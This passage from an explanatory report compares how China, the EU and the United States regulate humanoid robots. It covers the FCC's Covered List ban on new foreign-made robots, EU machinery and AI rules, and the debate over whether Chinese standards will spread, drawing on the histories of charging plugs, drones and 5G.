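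The regulation also requires makers to enable the recording of safety-related decisions made by software and the logging of safety software versions. China has proposed a mandatory standard on data recording, so one well-designed recorder might satisfy both the regulation and the Chinese standard.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk AI, which can include AI that controls a machine's safety. A 2026 amendment postponed these duties to August 2028 for AI built into products. The act already bans using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. A European care home that bought an emotion-reading robot like UBTech's U1 would probably have to stop it from inferring its nurses' emotions.

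### The American ban on new foreign robots

The United States has no federal safety law specific to humanoids. The industry group A3 publishes R15.06, the American version of ISO 10218, and the testing company UL has a standard for service robots. An IEEE study group published a framework for humanoid standards in 2025 that covers classification, stability and interaction with people. All of these are voluntary, but the workplace regulator can fine an employer that ignores a recognised hazard.

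On 28 July 2026 the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to its Covered List of equipment that threatens national security. The term covers mobile robots such as humanoids and robot dogs, according to the FCC's fact sheet. Equipment on the list can't get the radio-frequency authorisation that nearly every electronic product needs unless the Department of War grants a conditional approval. To get one, a company has to commit to a plan for moving production to the United States, according to the law firm Wiley's *Covered List Roundup* (2026).

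The listing depends on where a robot is made, so it also covers humanoids made in Germany or Korea. Models that were already authorised can stay on sale, but any new model or variant needs its own authorisation, according to Morrison Foerster's *Foreign-Produced Technology in the Crosshairs* (2026). *China's Unitree Robotics flags risks to future US sales under FCC restrictions* (Ma, 2026) reports that Unitree told investors its main existing products remain authorised but future ones might not get into the US. If a humanoid stays competitive for only a year or two, as Zhao Tongyang says, the exemption for existing models will be worth little by 2028.

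Even small hardware changes to an already authorised robot can require a waiver from the FCC. It granted one to Intel in October 2026 for foreign-made factory robots, according to TechRadar's *The FCC has started to ban gadgets with 'foreign surveillance chips' inside*. Software is easier to change for now, because authorised robots may receive updates that keep them working and fix vulnerabilities until at least 1 January 2029, according to Security Affairs' *FCC Restricts New Foreign Robots and Inverters Over Security Risks*. It is less clear whether this covers updates that teach a robot a new job.

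Congress has been considering further measures. The proposed GUARD Act would require security agencies to review humanoids and robot dogs from China and other designated adversaries, and would automatically restrict any not reviewed within a year, according to IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security fears* (2026). The House also passed a bill in July to stop the armed forces using Chinese robots, according to Chen's *US eyes ban on Chinese humanoid robots as US-China tech rivalry intensifies* (2026).

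The United States may impose tariffs on imported robots and industrial machinery. On 28 October, President Trump ordered talks with trading partners over these imports but set no new duty, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Directs Trade Talks on Robotics Imports, Leaves Tariffs Open* (2026).

### One robot in three markets

Suppose a company in Hangzhou has built a new 60-kilogram biped for parcel warehouses. These are the main things it would have to deal with in each market:

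| | China, December 2026 | EU, from 20 January 2027 | United States, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Market entry | No approval specific to humanoids | CE mark and a responsible importer | FCC authorisation, which first needs Department of War approval |
| Physical safety | General product law; GB/T standards if the maker claims them | Machinery Regulation, with an outside assessment for some learning systems | Voluntary standards; employers' duties at work |
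| Radio and network security | Radio type approval; cybersecurity law | Radio Equipment Directive | Part of the FCC process |
| AI and personal data | Data protection laws | Data protection law; AI Act | No general federal law; some state laws |
| Next change | Identity codes for all robots, then mandatory standards around 2029 | Cyber Resilience Act in December 2027; high-risk AI duties in August 2028 | Possible tariffs after trade talks |

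The company could start selling at home almost immediately. In Europe, it would have to do a lot of engineering and paperwork, but it would know which requirements to meet. In the United States, it could not sell its biped, however safe, unless it agreed to move production there.

### The argument over a Chinese default

Zhang (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at the University of Technology Sydney, argues that China is "writing the rulebook" for robots. In this argument, foreign companies will adopt Chinese standards without being forced to, because Chinese companies make most of the world's humanoids. For example, a Korean company that makes robot joints will build to the Chinese interface because it wants to sell to the biggest customers. If an Italian robot maker then finds that these joints are the cheapest, it will design its robot around them.

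Zhang adds that affordable Chinese robots spread Chinese technical standards to developing countries. A factory in Vietnam with no national standard to cite could copy a GB/T number from the manufacturer's brochure into its contract. Developing standards early also helps at ISO, where a country with a finished text and test results has an advantage over one with only an outline.

The opposing argument is that an importing country's law determines which products can be sold there. European inspectors will check whether a robot meets the EU's Machinery Regulation, and a Chinese certificate can't show that it does unless the tests behind it match European requirements. Manufacturers will therefore design the robots they sell in Europe to meet European law, whatever standards they follow at home.

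Distrust over security strengthens this case because building a better robot doesn't remove it. According to the US determination behind the FCC's decision, a foreign state could use robots to watch Americans or could take control of the robots remotely. A humanoid has cameras, microphones and strong arms, so this worry is more serious than it would be for a simple appliance. IANS's *US lawmakers target Chinese robots over security* (2026) reported that Michael Robbins, who heads a trade association for uncrewed vehicles, told Congress that China was repeating its drone "playbook". His association's members compete with Chinese companies, so his claim calls for some caution. AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reported that Beijing called the ban protectionist. The demand that companies move production supports that view, but the US determination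 openly lists dependence on foreign supply among its reasons.

Zhang expects many companies to respond with "dual-stack" products, designed for two sets of rules. She doesn't think a complete split is inevitable, because supply chains still depend on one another and ISO's robotics committee gives both sides somewhere to agree on basic safety.

### Charging plugs, drones and 5G

Electric-car charging is the best test of the argument about interfaces. China has been the largest market for electric cars since 2015 and has its own fast-charging plug. In 2014 the IEC included that plug in an international standard, alongside Japanese, American and European ones, but it did not become the world's default. EU law required public fast chargers to offer the European plug, so Chinese carmakers fit a European socket to the cars they sell in the EU. The Chinese plug has spread mainly to countries that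 import many Chinese cars and had few chargers before, such as Uzbekistan.

Tesla's experience also suggests that the largest company can set the standard for an interface only if governments leave the choice open. Tesla's plug became the American standard after other carmakers adopted it, because Tesla had the largest fast-charging network and no law prevented it. In Europe, the law required the European plug, so Tesla switched to it.

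Interfaces for robot parts could spread more easily than charging plugs did, because a joint only has to fit the robot, while a plug has to fit thousands of public chargers. A European maker can use Chinese joints without asking anyone else to change. But changing a socket for export is fairly cheap, while changing how a biped stops in an emergency could mean redesigning much of the robot.

Drones are a better guide to security restrictions. The Chinese company DJI came to dominate the world market, and it certified its drones under European rules. Its market share did not protect it in the United States, where the FCC put foreign-made drones on the Covered List in December 2025, seven months before it added robots. The FCC had updated the drone entry four times by the end of July 2026, and it now exempts toy drones and, until 2028, some models that the Pentagon had cleared. Robot makers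 might hope for similar exceptions. But according to the law firm Pillsbury, the FCC has also proposed to stop imports of some "military-grade" foreign drones that it had already approved. If it did the same for robots, Unitree could lose the US sales it still has.

Huawei helped write the global 5G standard and holds many of the patents that every 5G phone needs. The US FCC put Huawei's equipment on its Covered List in 2021, and several other countries excluded it from their networks, but phones and masts in all these countries still use the same standard. If ISO adopted Chinese test methods or data formats, Chinese engineers could similarly influence robots even in countries that ban Chinese humanoids.

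On this evidence, Chinese rules are most likely to become the default for parts and data, and for complete robots in countries without rules of their own. They are much less likely to determine Europe's safety requirements for robots. Chinese parts may also reach American robots, because the FCC's ban on components applies only to companies on the Covered List, such as Huawei, and the list includes no humanoid maker or joint supplier. An American company could probably still buy Chinese joints, unless the Department of War counts a robot full of them as foreign-produced. But the title of the White House's *Adjusting Imports of Robotics, Industrial Machinery, and Their Parts and Components* (2026) also covers parts. *Who Builds the Machines That Build the Machines?* (Sun, 2026) gives 26 April 2027 as the end date for the talks that the White House started. A tariff on joints could make Chinese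 ones too expensive for American companies.
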